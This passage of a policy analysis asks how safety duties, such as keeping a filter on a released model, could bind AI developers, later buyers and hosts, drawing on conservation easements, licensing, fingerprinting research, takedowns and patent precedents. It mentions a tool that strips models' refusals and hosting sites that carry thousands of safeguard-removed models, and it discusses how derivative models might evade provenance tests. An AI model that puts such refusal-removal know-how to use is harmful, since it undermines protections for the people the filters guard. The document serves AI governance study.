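Later owners didn't choose the restriction, so one might expect them to resent it more than the people who granted it. The available counts mostly support that expectation. The first row comes from a Land Trust Alliance survey that Jay cites in *Enforcing Perpetual Conservation Easements Against Third-Party Violators*.

| Disputes | Original owners | Later owners | Outsiders such as neighbors |
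|---|---|---|---|
| 21 litigated cases, survey published in 2000 | 0 | 19 | 2 |
| 25 major easement disputes, 2008 survey | Not reported separately | 16 | Not reported separately |
| Claims Terrafirma covered, 2013–2025 | 43 | 147 | 124 |
| All claims to Terrafirma | 22% | 29% | 48% |

These counts don't show how much of the land later owners held. If they held 77% of it, their 147 covered claims, against 43 for original owners, would only match their share. The older figures are stronger evidence. Local and regional trusts held more than twice as many easements in 2003 as in 1998, so in 2008 many properties probably still belonged to the people who had granted the easements. Yet later owners accounted for 16 of the 25 major disputes.

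Original owners have become a bigger problem since then. Their covered disputes now cost an average of $36,841, compared with $26,105 for later owners. The Land Trust Alliance of British Columbia (2021) had instead judged that the most expensive cases come from wealthy later owners or neighbors who want their own way at any cost. Both may be right, because a group with a lower average can still have the most expensive cases. At least one American case has cost more than $3 million.

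For models, this suggests that whoever has the right to enforce a safety duty should worry about the original developer as well as later recipients of the weights. A developer that accepts a duty when it releases a model may regret doing so once a competitor releases a similar model without one.

### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

Property scholar Julia Mahoney made the best-known case against perpetual easements in a 2002 article, "Perpetual Restrictions on Land and the Problem of the Future". She argued that people today can't know which land their descendants will want to protect, and that climate and wildlife may change so much that a restriction no longer protects anything. Olmsted (2008) says she favors time-limited easements, or perhaps no easements at all, and objects that this could leave future generations with less of the natural world.

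Thompson, in *The Trouble with Time*, replies that an easement leaves the decision with later generations but moves it from one private owner to a land trust or the public, which makes development less likely but still possible. Mahoney's objection therefore depends on how hard it is to change an easement. Each way of changing an easement could also let somebody weaken a safety duty attached to model weights.

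The easiest way to end a conservation easement is by agreement between the landowner and the holder. The Uniform Act lets people modify or end a conservation easement in the same way as other easements, although charity law may limit what a land trust can give away. Jay's *When Perpetual is Not Forever* (2012) finds the legal rules on amendment and termination inconsistent. *Perpetual Trusts, Conservation Servitudes, and the Problem of the Future* warns that a developer and a holder could collude to end an easement. Public holders can also abandon easements. County of Santa Cruz's *Policy Limiting Abandonments of Open Space Conservation Easements* (1999) records that the county's board had approved abandoning an easement on four of five parcels.

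An owner can also look for a more lenient holder. In one case that Rissman and Butsic describe, a land trust transferred an easement to an organization that the land's wealthy owner considered more flexible. The owner of a nearby ranch heard about it and asked the same trust for permission to enlarge a house, then for a transfer. The trust refused both requests. E could similarly press for a transfer to a holder that depended on E for money.

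Changed conditions can also justify ending a restriction. A court may release land from an easement that protects a species' habitat if the habitat can no longer support the species. The same rule could sensibly end a duty to run M with a filter that no longer stops anything. But E could also argue that M's filter no longer protects anyone because attackers can download equally capable models without one. Land trusts can better answer the similar argument that nearby development has made an easement pointless, since building on the surrounding farms may make the last open field more valuable to the public.

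McLaughlin's 2005 article proposes that courts apply *cy pres* to conservation easements. This doctrine from charity law redirects a gift to a similar purpose when the original one fails. In McLaughlin's view, a past owner's wishes should control the land only while the public benefit justifies enforcing them. A judge using *cy pres* could replace M's obsolete filter with a better safeguard instead of ending the duty. This route is the hardest for E to abuse, but M might be out of use by the time the court ruled.

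### A hypothetical safety easement on M

The following hypothetical easement adapts the Uniform Act to M to test the comparison. Its clauses do not come from any existing statute. Suppose a legislature allows A to grant a safety easement to H, a nonprofit.

1. **Grant.** Before releasing M, A gives H the right to enforce certain duties against A and later holders. The statute creates this right, so it doesn't depend on copyright. That is a bigger step than the Uniform Act took, because Ruth already owned her farm. If A had released some copies earlier, they would stay free of the duties, much as an earlier mortgage does.
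2. **Holder.** H must have AI safety as one of its purposes and enough money to monitor M. Neither A nor any company that hosts models may appoint H's directors.
3. **Acceptance and registration.** The duties begin when H accepts them and registers M. Registration binds businesses that host M or sell access to it, whether or not they search the register. Private users such as D are bound only if they know about the easement. Omar needs the land records to be sure of his title, but D can download M without going near a register.
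4. **Duties.** Nobody may use M to attack infrastructure. Anyone who offers M to others must run a filter that blocks at least 95% of the requests in a test that H publishes and updates each year.
5. **Derivative models.** The duties follow any model that someone builds from M's weights, just as an easement follows each part of a farm that an owner divides. H has to prove that the model came from M. Distilled models are therefore exempt.
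6. **Inspection.** H may send test requests to any service that runs M and may ask its operator for records. H has no right to search private computers.
7. **Enforcement.** H can obtain an injunction without proving that it lost money. It can also claim five times what the operator saved by breaking the duty, a multiple that Connecticut uses for encroachments on open land, where damages can reach five times the cost of restoration. If C saves $100,000 a year by switching off the filter, two years without it could cost C $1 million. A public authority may sue if H doesn't.
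8. **Changes and expiry.** The ban on attacks has no end date. The filter duty expires after ten years unless H renews it. H may accept another safeguard that performs at least as well, but only a court can approve a weaker one, after public notice. E can't release itself by buying A.

The easement would work best against A, C and E because they are identifiable businesses, and H could test C's service from its office more cheaply than a land trust can inspect a remote ranch. B would be harder to supervise if it published a model but ran no service. The easement would remain mostly unenforceable against D.

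Land has features that make enforcement easier, and no statute can give them to weights. Omar can't move the farm to another country, but C can copy M to a foreign server in minutes. A farm can also have only a limited number of owners. Pidot's extreme example is an easement over 760,000 acres that allows division into 1,000-acre lots, so the easement holder could have to deal with 760 landowners. That many people may obtain copies of a popular model within a day. If an owner builds a house in breach of an easement, a court can order its removal, but an unfiltered copy of M may have spread before a court acts.

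### Paying an independent enforcer

H is the part of the easement most worth copying, because it could sue when A won't and the victims of an attack can't. But a right to sue is of little use without money. In the 2008 survey, the median land trust had an annual budget of $60,000, and 64% of trusts had no endowment for looking after their land. A large hosting company could easily outspend such an organization. The Land Trust Alliance reports that landowners and neighbors increasingly use court delays to raise costs, and that some demand millions of dollars in counterclaims.

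Suppose H monitors 40 companies that host M, at $5,000 each per year. That costs $200,000 a year, not counting lawsuits. Paying for this indefinitely would take a $5 million endowment earning 4%, while ten years would take at most $2 million. A should pay before M's release, because H would hesitate to sue a company that decided each year whether to fund it.

A tax deduction like Ruth's wouldn't persuade A to pay. The deduction depends on how much an easement lowers a property's market value, and a free model has no price to lower. Governments also obtain some conservation easements by making them a condition of a building permit. A legislature could similarly require a safety easement from AI developers that want public money or government contracts.

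Holders of safety easements could share legal costs through an insurer, as land trusts do. Under an early proposal for land trust insurance, the expected premium was about $60 per parcel each year for up to $500,000 of legal costs. That premium is affordable only because few parcels end up in court at once. Models are riskier to insure together because if someone publishes an easy way to remove M's filter, H could face disputes with all 40 hosting companies in the same month.

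## Tracing copies and modified versions of a model

To enforce a filter duty against those 40 hosting companies, H would have to know that they were running M. C might sell access to M under a new name, as Cursor did with Kimi K2.5 until users noticed the old name inside the product. If C denied the connection, H would have to prove that C's model came from M. A would face the same problem in a lawsuit over its license.

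A developer can get this proof in two ways. It can place a mark in its model before release and later look for that mark in a suspect model, or it can leave its model unchanged and test whether the suspect resembles it more than an unrelated model would. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (2026) calls the first method watermarking and the second fingerprinting, but other papers use "fingerprint" for both. The developer can't use a mark to trace copies that people downloaded before the mark was added.

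### Marks placed before release

The simplest mark is a secret question and answer. A trains M to give an odd reply to an odd question, then asks C's service the same question to see whether it gives that reply. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) warns that such marks can be weakened by fine-tuning, merging, quantization, pruning (deleting some of the weights) or a change in the instructions that a host gives the model.

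Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, spread the mark across a whole subject instead. Their method, PROSE, has four steps.

1. The developer chooses a subject, such as mathematics or medical diagnosis, and makes a private list of patterns for the last sentence of an answer. A pattern fixes how the ideas in the sentence relate to each other but leaves the words and numbers free.
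2. A second model writes answers that end in these patterns, and software discards the ones that don't fit.
3. The developer fine-tunes its model on an equal mix of these answers and ordinary ones, so that the model picks up the habit only in the chosen subject.
4. To test a suspect, the developer asks it 100 new, ordinary questions on the subject and counts the answers that end in one of the patterns.

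The researchers estimated from tests on unmarked models that at most about 3% of an unrelated model's answers would match by chance. They count a model as marked if more than 22 of the 100 answers match, and they calculate that an unrelated model would exceed this threshold at most once in a thousand tests. The tester only needs to send questions and read the replies.

Sun and colleagues tested PROSE on three models of about three to seven billion weights, under conditions that included fine-tuning, quantization and pruning. It detected the mark in all 57 combinations of model and condition. The mark also survived distillation, even when only 5% of the new model's training data came from the marked subject. The researchers did not set out to make the mark withstand merging.

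The test flagged none of the three unmarked models, but a test that wrongly flagged half of all unrelated models would still flag none of three one time in eight. The calculated rate of one in a thousand is more informative, though it assumes that no unrelated model uses the patterns much more often than the models the researchers checked. A company that had trained its model to write in a similar style could reasonably dispute that assumption.

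### Tests that need no mark

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little, so a derivative model keeps giving many of the same answers as its parent. Unrelated models also agree some of the time, so *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts how often the suspect model's output matches the parent's and compares this with how often it matches the output of several unrelated models. If C's model agrees with M on 45 of 100 prompts and with the closest unrelated model on 44, the result is very weak evidence that C's model derives from M. If it agrees with the closest unrelated model on only 20, the result suggests that it does.

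The choice of questions matters because two models that both name Paris as the capital of France may simply have been trained on the same encyclopedia. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) therefore looks for shared mistakes. It selects multiple-choice questions for which the original model chooses the same wrong answer regardless of the order of the options, and unrelated models rarely choose that answer. It then puts these questions to the suspected copy and counts the matching answers.

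One demonstration compared two models with Qwen2.5-7B. On 40 randomly chosen questions, a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to follow instructions gave the same answer as the original 32 times, and a model the researchers classed as unrelated did so 21 times. On 40 questions that Stemma selected, the instruction-trained version matched the original 39 times and the other model matched it 10 times.

Zhang and colleagues then tested 770 pairs of models drawn from 56 published ones. With the threshold set so that the test wrongly flagged 1% of unrelated pairs, it detected 87.8% of related pairs. In a second experiment, on 91 deployments with different settings, it detected 93.5% at the same false positive rate. The 87.8% figure averages over several kinds of modification, so the rate for merged or distilled models alone could be quite different. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the operator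 isn't trying to evade the test.

Even a 1% error rate matters when H is searching a whole market. Suppose H tests 1,000 services, of which 20 run a model derived from M. At roughly these rates, H would find 18 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 10 of the other 980, so more than a third of the flagged services would not be running a model derived from M. H can use the test to decide which services to investigate further, but would be unwise to accuse a company publicly on that result alone.

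A can get better evidence if it has the suspect's weights. B publishes its model, so A can download the file and compare it with M number by number. After light fine-tuning, most of B's weights will still be very close to M's, which would be extremely unlikely if the two models had started from different random numbers. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares the models' internal computations instead, and reports that this method still separates related from unrelated models after fine-tuning, pruning, quantization and merging. C keeps its file private, so A would probably need a court order to examine it. A could use the results of a text-only test to argue for the order.

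Another test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025), uses the order of a model's training data, since later examples leave a stronger trace in the model than earlier ones. If C's model predicts texts from late in M's training better than texts from early in it, C's model probably came from M, because an independent model's predictions should not depend on M's training order. The test can also use text that a suspect model has already produced.

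These methods differ in how much they depend on A. H could run Stemma without help because M's weights are public, but it would need the private patterns to run PROSE and A's records to run the training-order test. An enforcer that may have to act against A, or against E after it buys A, should therefore get the patterns and the records before the release.

### Proving misuse

Even proof that C runs a derivative of M doesn't establish that C did anything wrong, since A's license allows C to host it. The test also can't distinguish C's licensed copy from an unlicensed one, because everyone who downloads M receives the same file. If A instead shared M confidentially with ten companies, it could put a different mark in each company's copy. A could then trace a leaked copy to the company that had received it.

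The further evidence A needs depends on the license term. To check whether C runs a required filter, H can send C's service 1,000 dangerous requests and count how many it blocks. To check whether B trained M to stop refusing such requests, A can download B's model and send it the same ones. But whether a customer broke a ban on attacking infrastructure depends on what they did with the answers, and the only record of that may be in C's logs, if C keeps any. When D runs M at home, no company has logs of its use.

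An output watermark could recover some of this information. A common design uses secret rules to divide the model's vocabulary into two lists and slightly favors words from one, so a long enough text contains more of those words than chance would explain. The software that runs the model normally adds this watermark, so D can avoid it by choosing software that doesn't. Researchers have also trained the weights themselves to produce watermarked text. Either way, a watermark in a fraudulent email would link the email to the model but wouldn't identify the sender.

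McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025), in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence*, say that tools for tracking whether people obey use restrictions are "severely lacking". In the first of the paper's two case studies, they put a license generator online in March 2024, with 10 mandatory restrictions and 15 optional ones. Within 14 months, people had used it to make 308 licenses, more than half of which covered models. Users most often chose restrictions on deception, illegal acts and malware, and least often chose those on death or bodily harm.

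For the second, they examined about 1.7 million models on Hugging Face. Almost 650,000 had a license, and 12.1% of these licenses, covering roughly 78,000 models, restricted use. If the categories match those in the January 2024 count by McDuff and others, the number of restricted models had nearly doubled since then while their share had halved.

The paper's argument is sound, but both case studies support it only indirectly because they measure how many developers adopt restrictions. Software companies find license violations by scanning code, reviewing it by hand and collecting complaints. A scan can find a model in a program without showing what the program's users do with it. McDuff and colleagues propose model fingerprints, output watermarks and a public channel for reporting violations. Fingerprints trace models and watermarks trace texts. Only the reporting channel could provide evidence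 of use, and only if somebody sees the misuse and recognizes the model. McDuff and colleagues expect that without such tools, developers may instead try to make their models perform badly at forbidden tasks.

### Gated downloads

Some companies can act on much weaker evidence than a court would need. A site that hosts M can refuse a download or delete a page, and a cloud company can close an account. An app store could remove a product built on M, although it reviews the app and may not know which model the app uses.

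A gate is the earliest of these controls. Hugging Face's *Gated models* explains that users must share their username and email address with the model's author before they can download the files from a gated page. The author can also ask for more information. Hugging Face approves requests automatically by default, but the author can choose to approve them by hand. With automatic approval, a gate keeps almost nobody out, but it gives A a list of people who have the model. If the page also asks them to accept the license, A has some evidence that they agreed to it.

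Manual review of access requests can keep people from getting a model. In *Request for reconsideration of gated model access*, the user hallowheart, whose request for Meta's SAM 3 model had failed, gave an affiliation with the Harbin Institute of Technology, promised to use the model only for robotics research, and asked Meta to reconsider. But a gate restricts downloads only from the page it is on. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, someone waiting for access to Llama models learned that other people had uploaded ungated copies.

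Cloud companies also gate access to models. According to AWS's *Restrict access to JumpStart gated models*, a customer who accepts a gated model's license can use and fine-tune the model, though the customer's administrator can block staff from fine-tuning it. Because a cloud company bills its customers, it usually knows more about their identity than an email address would show.

### Takedown requests

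Takedown requests in the United States are made under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). A host that distributes infringing files can be sued for damages, but GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* explains that the law protects a host from liability for its users' uploads if it follows the rules on notices. The host therefore has good reason to remove a file first and let others decide who owns it. If the uploader files a formal reply, GitHub requires the complaining party to go to court to keep the file down.

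A DMCA takedown request suits a developer whose copyright is doubtful, as long as nobody contests it. If B did, A would have to let B's model go back online or defend its copyright claim in court, where it could lose. The DMCA doesn't cover requests based only on a broken promise.

Meta sent takedown notices after its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023. Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023) says the full model was online within days. Hugging Face's public list, *Takedown notices*, records a notice from Meta on March 6. Two weeks later, Meta (2023) wrote to GitHub about a repository called llama-dl and said that most of its copies also infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta alleged "copyright infringement or improper/unauthorized use", and a Hugging Face employee, osanseviero, reported the same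 two grounds in *Legal issue(s)*. Meta seems to have included improper or unauthorized use in case the copyright claim failed. The notices didn't stop the copying, and Meta eventually gave up.

A dispute in May 2026 was closer to a safety matter. It involved Heretic, a tool that removes a model's trained refusals, whose developers also published models they had altered with it. Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*, a summary of the project's own announcement, reports that the developers deleted every model derived from Llama after a firm acting for Meta contacted them. Meta got these models removed without suing, but the developers also set up a mirror of the project in Germany and began work on ways to distribute models without relying on any one host. AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project* adds that Meta's exact legal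 claims were not fully public, so the case doesn't show whether Meta relied on copyright or on its license.

### A host's own rules

A host can enforce its own terms without a copyright claim. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, notes that Hugging Face may remove anything at its sole discretion. This removal power is probably the most useful one for safety, because it doesn't depend on who owns the weights or what the model's license says.

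Hugging Face has removed modified models unevenly. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that in early October the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader had advertised for "offensive cyber". Other altered models from the same uploader stayed up, and in July the site had hosted more than 6,500 models whose labels indicated that their safeguards had been removed. The site's policy bans models designed to gain unauthorized access to systems or write malicious code. A model that answers every request isn't necessarily designed for those purposes, and the company did not explain how it decides which models to ban. It may also have less reason to be strict now that it belongs to NVIDIA, which publishes open-weight models itself.

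Hugging Face's record on sexual images is no better. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) describes an investigation by the watchdog AI Forensics in which seven of nine leading image tools on the site undressed a woman on request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation. *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026) reports that France's high commissioner for children referred the findings to the European Commission and two French authorities. A year earlier, Hugging Face had told Transformer, for its article *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, that it was always working to identify such content, and asked people to report it.

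Removing models from one site can also just move them to another. In May 2025, Civitai, another model-sharing site, announced a ban on models that imitate real people, after pressure from its payment processors, which had no stake in the models' licenses. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how Civitai users organized to save the models before the deadline and uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face.

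### How visible B, C and D are

B is the easiest to find because its model has a public page, which may name M as the base model, and anyone can download and test the file. A host can delete the page the same day, but A can't see who downloaded B's version before that or what they are doing with it.

Because C offers a service, A or H can open an account, run a text-only test for descent, and then check the filter. They would need C's logs to learn what its customers ask for. C also depends on other companies for computing and payments, and any of them could put pressure on it more quickly than a court.

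D got M from a mirror site, so D never went through A's gate and isn't on A's list. The mirror's operator might have recorded an internet address and might be willing to share it. If D uses M to attack a water company, the police may eventually find the copy on D's computer, but by then D will face consequences more serious than those for breaching the license.

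## Whether a license can bind the developer and its buyers

A model's developer is easier to find than its downstream users and knows more about the model than they do. But the developer's license doesn't restrict the developer itself, or a buyer that acquires the developer or its rights in the model.

### Why the owner needs no permission

A developer can require everyone who licenses its model to run a safety filter and still run the model without one itself. If the developer holds a copyright in the model, anyone else who distributes the model without its permission infringes that copyright, but the developer can't infringe its own copyright. If the license is only a contract, only the licensee has promised to run the filter.

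A buyer can get the developer's freedom from the license's safety obligations in two ways. If it buys the developer's shares, the developer still exists and keeps its existing obligations, but the license never imposed any safety obligations on it. If the buyer acquires only the rights in the model, it replaces the developer as the party that gives others permission to use it.

The law does protect people who already have permission. Under section 205(e) of the U.S. Copyright Act, a nonexclusive license generally survives a sale of the copyright if it is in writing and signed by the owner or its agent, and the licensee obtained it before the sale. B could rely on this rule if M has a copyright, though E might dispute whether A "signed" a license file that it only posted on a download page. Similarly, the National Research Council's *Transfers of Patents with Licensing Commitments* (2013)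 reports that a number of courts and national laws make a patent's buyer respect licenses that the previous owner granted.

These rules stop E from taking away B's permission, but they don't require E to run a filter. They could even hinder safety, because if A's license was irrevocable and E later discovers a dangerous fault in M, E can't impose stricter terms on B's existing copy.

### Waiver, relicensing and replacement

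Even the duties that A's license places on other people last only as long as the owner wants, because the owner can waive a term for a licensee. Suppose the filter costs C $100,000 a year, and C offers A $50,000 a year for permission to switch it off. Both companies gain if A accepts, and the people the filter protects have no say. Meta waived a term for a whole class of users when it let American defense agencies use Llama despite the license's ban on military use. A could promise in the license never to grant waivers, but it would be making that promise to B and C, which could release A from it.

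The owner can also publish the same weights under a new license. Arcee AI, an American developer, moved its Trinity models to the permissive OpenMDW license, according to a post by cross on the license's blog. If A did this with M, B could download the same file under the new license and run it without the filter. A's earlier agreement with B might still formally apply, but A would be unlikely to sue over it. However, A couldn't drop use restrictions that M had inherited from someone else's model.

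Replacement costs the most. A trains a new model, M2, and moves its customers to it. M's license stays unchanged but doesn't cover M2, so A can choose any terms for M2.

Z.ai's releases show how quickly a developer can change its license terms. The company released GLM-5, GLM-5.1, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 between February and August 2026. Brand and Lambert report that GLM-5.2 and earlier versions had the MIT license, so Z.ai introduced the security review for the largest hosting companies only with the fourth release. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai had not announced the license when it launched GLM-5.3, about two weeks before the weights were due. Companies that had built products on GLM-5.2 had no right to be consulted, but they could keep using it under its old terms because the new license applied only to GLM-5.3.

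Z.ai made its terms stricter, but a developer can also loosen its terms when it releases a new version. Suppose Z.ai had attached a filter duty to GLM-5 in February and then released the next three versions under the MIT license. By August, the duty would have covered a model three versions behind the latest. Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 reports a score of 66.9 on DeepSWE, a software engineering test, compared with 46.2 for GLM-5.2. Customers who wanted help with programming would have had a good reason to switch to GLM-5.3, which the filter duty would not have covered.

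### Could a duty attach to a model line?

A duty could cover a whole line of models instead of one file of weights, but someone would have to define the line, and the definition used for derivative models may not work. The GLM-5.3 model card states that GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2, and that all its gains come from post-training, the further training that turns a base model into a finished product. If Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training the base model again, then GLM-5.3 was not built from GLM-5.2. A duty on GLM-5.2 "and anything built from it" would then cover a slightly fine-tuned version that B published, but not Z.ai's own much more capable successor.

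The table shows how five definitions would apply if the duty had begun with GLM-5.2. noze lists 321.3 billion weights for GLM-5.3-Flash, the smaller MIT-licensed model, and 753.3 billion for GLM-5.3.

| What the duty covers | GLM-5.3 | GLM-5.3-Flash | A later model with a new base and a new name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models built from GLM-5.2's released weights | Only if Z.ai started from those weights | Unclear | No |
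| Models built from the same base model | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Models with "GLM-5" in their names | Yes | Yes | No |
| Models that Z.ai offers customers for the same work | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Z.ai models that match GLM-5.2's 29 completed tasks on ExploitGym | Yes, with 105 | Depends on its score | Depends on its score |

A definition by name is the easiest to apply but also the easiest to escape. A definition by base model is harder to escape because training a new base model is expensive, though leading developers do it regularly. The test based on hacking skill follows the danger most closely, but it could cover too much after a sale. If E already had a model of its own that completed 200 of the tasks, buying A might place that model under A's old duty. A reasonable compromise would cover any model that shares M's base, plus any model that A or E offers to M's customers as a replacement.

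A license can't attach a duty to weights that don't exist yet, however it defines the weights it covers. A duty on future models is a promise about what the developer will do, so someone other than the developer must be able to enforce it.

### The license between OpenAI and Microsoft

A business partner can receive such a promise. OpenAI licenses its closed models to Microsoft under a private agreement, which the companies revised in October 2025. According to Microsoft (2025), the revision extended its rights to OpenAI's models to 2032 and added models created after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.

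The announcement doesn't define the guardrails, say who would judge them or explain what happens if they are missing. It is also unclear who owes the duty. OpenAI might have to supply models that already contain guardrails, or Microsoft might have rights only while it keeps guardrails in place.

Two other terms set more specific limits. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before OpenAI declared that AGI existed, the resulting models would be subject to compute thresholds. The companies put these thresholds well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. OpenAI could release open-weight models that met "requisite capability criteria".

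The term on open-weight models restricts the developer's use of its own work, which a public license cannot do. Its purpose was probably commercial, since a free release could have undercut Microsoft's exclusive rights. But a partner that cared about safety could ask for a similar term, which would apply whether or not anyone owns the weights.

The agreement's weakness is that the two companies can change it whenever they both want to. Six months later, Microsoft (2026) announced an amendment that kept its license through 2032 but made it non-exclusive. The announcement mentions neither guardrails nor capability criteria. The amended agreement may still contain them, but outsiders can't tell and could not have objected if the companies had removed them. Microsoft also has mixed motives as an enforcer. It kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive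 licence to OpenAI’s technology*, so a lawsuit that hurt OpenAI would also hurt Microsoft.

### The foundation that keeps Qt free

A nonprofit with one purpose is less likely to trade away a promise. The KDE community relies on Qt, a set of tools for building graphical interfaces, for its free desktop software. In 1998 Qt's owner, Trolltech, and KDE's nonprofit organization set up the KDE Free Qt Foundation. The Qt Company's *Why do you have an agreement with KDE about your licensing* explains that KDE wanted Qt to remain available under open source terms even if Trolltech was acquired or went bankrupt. A free license on the current version couldn't guarantee that, because the owner might stop releasing new versions under it.

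Qt's owner therefore made an agreement with the foundation. According to OSnews, if the company discontinues the open source edition, the foundation has the right to release Qt under a permissive license within 12 months. Such a release would hurt the company because customers who buy commercial licenses for Qt could stop paying. The foundation doesn't have to prove a financial loss or wait for the company to cooperate.

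The agreement survived Nokia's purchase of Trolltech and its later sale of Qt to Digia, which then founded The Qt Company. KDE's *Qt guaranteed stay free and open* (2016) credits careful wording for that survival. The agreement's compatibility rules also apply when new modules replace old functionality, so the owner can't avoid them just by rewriting part of Qt. A promise about a line of models would need a similar rule.

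The foundation's remedy is to release Qt more freely, which gives users what the owner tried to withhold. This would not suit a safety promise, because releasing an unsafe model more freely would make the danger worse. A could instead leave a large deposit with a foundation and forfeit part of it for each month that M runs without a filter. The amount forfeited would have to be low enough that a court wouldn't treat it as a penalty.

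### An independent steward

A stronger arrangement would transfer ownership from the developer, A, to a steward. Suppose the steward is T, an independent nonprofit. T would own whatever rights exist in M, and A would need T's permission like everyone else. An easement holder, by contrast, can enforce a duty on land that belongs to someone else.

1. Before releasing M, A transfers all its rights in M to T and promises to do the same with later models in the line.
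2. T licenses M back to A. A may run, modify and sell access to M as long as it keeps a working filter in place.
3. T also issues the licenses to B and other users, so A can't waive their duties or relicense M.
4. A may not transfer its license or any unreleased weights without T's consent, and T may end the license if E takes control of A without accepting the same terms.

If E then buys A, it gets A's permission and A's duties, but not the power to change them.

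T and A could still agree to weaken the terms, much as Microsoft and OpenAI can amend theirs. As in the hypothetical safety easement, T's founding documents could make this harder by requiring a court to approve any weaker safeguard and barring A and E from appointing T's directors.

Funding creates a conflict too. Suppose M earns $50 million a year and A pays T 1% of that, or $500,000. T would lose this income by ending A's license, so it would have a reason to overlook breaches. As with the easement, a fixed payment before release would avoid the problem. But A would lose much more than the fee by giving up ownership of M, because investors value a developer partly for its models and lenders can't take M as security if A no longer owns it. A would probably insist on a long license that T could end only for serious breaches.

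The arrangement is much weaker if the weights carry no property right, because A then has nothing to transfer. Even if A deleted every copy of M, it could download the model again from the same mirror site as D. T would still have a contract, in which A could promise to run a filter with any copy of M, wherever it came from. That contract would still bind A after E bought A's shares. If E bought only the weights, it would owe T nothing unless it had signed its own agreement. T could sue A for failing to get that signature, but E would already have the weights.

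T could have stronger protection if A never releases the model. A could encrypt the weights and run them only on machines that need a key from T. If A switched off the filter, T could withhold the key without first going to court. The key requirement would make A's service depend on T, and A's customers would lose access whenever T's system failed. T would also need very good security, since a thief with the key and the encrypted file could run M anywhere. The weights could also remain a trade secret, so T might have a claim against a buyer who knew that A had broken its duty of confidence.

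### The $1,000 promise in *N-Data*

Regulators have sometimes held a buyer to an earlier owner's promise. The best-known American example concerns patents that a technical standard requires. Once manufacturers have built the standard into their products, they can't easily change it, so a patent owner could demand a very high price. Standards bodies therefore ask patent owners to commit to reasonable terms in advance.

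In 1994 National Semiconductor wanted the IEEE, an engineering association, to use its NWay technology in a faster version of Ethernet, the standard for wired computer networks. NWay lets two devices work out the best settings for their connection. National promised in a letter to license NWay to anyone who asked, for a one-time fee of $1,000, and the IEEE adopted the technology.

According to an analysis in the Federal Register (2008), National transferred the patents in 1998 to a start-up called Vertical Networks, which had a copy of the letter and accepted in writing that commitments to standards bodies might limit the patents. In 2002 Vertical told the IEEE that new terms superseded the promise, and it then collected far more than $1,000 from each of several companies. It later transferred the patents to N-Data, which belonged to Vertical's outside patent lawyer. Dell sent N-Data a check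 for $1,000, but N-Data refused it a license.

Although N-Data had never promised the IEEE anything, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer protection law, accused it of unfair competition and an unfair business practice. N-Data settled without admitting a violation (FTC, 2008). Under the order, which lasts 20 years, N-Data may not enforce the patents against a company unless it has first offered that company the $1,000 license. It may transfer the patents only to a buyer that agrees to obey the order.

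N-Data objected that other companies had revised their letters to the IEEE, and that the IEEE's rules had not expressly made such letters irrevocable until 2002. In its reply, the FTC quoted the IEEE's view that a letter its author could revoke at any time "would effectively be a non-assurance".

Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. One, Chairman Deborah Majoras, argued that the majority had found no meaningful limit on what counted as unfair competition, and that consumer protection law was not meant to protect large corporations. The majority replied in the *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2008) that patents could otherwise pass to owners "less interested in honoring commitments than in exploiting industry lock-in". The FTC's analysis did set some limits. Breaking an earlier owner's promise is not enough by itself, and it mattered that the industry had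 relied on the promise and could no longer switch to another technology.

Those limits make *N-Data* only a partial precedent for M. Suppose A publicly promises to keep a filter on M, and E, knowing about the promise, buys the rights and removes the filter. E's knowledge resembles N-Data's, but most companies that use M can switch to another model. The customers of a water company attacked with M, by contrast, can't avoid the injury. Unavoidable injury is one part of the FTC's test for an unfair practice, but these customers probably never relied on A's promise.

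The remedy would also be harder to enforce against E than against N-Data. N-Data had to go to court to collect royalties from companies that refused to pay, so an order not to sue was nearly enough to protect those companies. E can switch off a filter on its own, so the FTC would have to keep checking E's servers.

### Should commitments follow patents automatically?

*N-Data* ended in a settlement, so it didn't establish a general rule that promises follow patents. The debate has continued over FRAND commitments, promises to license on fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms. Kesan and Hayes (2014), in *FRAND's Forever*, conclude that contract law alone doesn't bind a buyer who hasn't explicitly agreed to the commitment. They propose treating the commitment more like a property right that stays with the patent.

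Standards bodies use something close to a flow-down clause. Kesan and Hayes found that the IEEE and China's AVS group require the seller of a patent to obtain the buyer's agreement. The International Telecommunication Union sometimes requires only reasonable efforts. ETSI, the European telecommunications body, has to seek a new commitment itself if a patent becomes unavailable, and it may scrap the standard if the owner refuses. Nobody can make a comparable threat against E, because no one can withdraw M from the people who already have it.

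The National Research Council wants the law to transfer commitments automatically with the patents, because a seller may fail to bind the buyer by contract. It also recommends a public record of every patent transfer, since users may not know who the current owner is. It is unsure whether courts would make buyers honor these commitments without legislation, because American law treats patents as personal property and mostly rejects servitudes on it. If patents need legislation for this purpose even though they are undoubtedly property, model weights need it even more.

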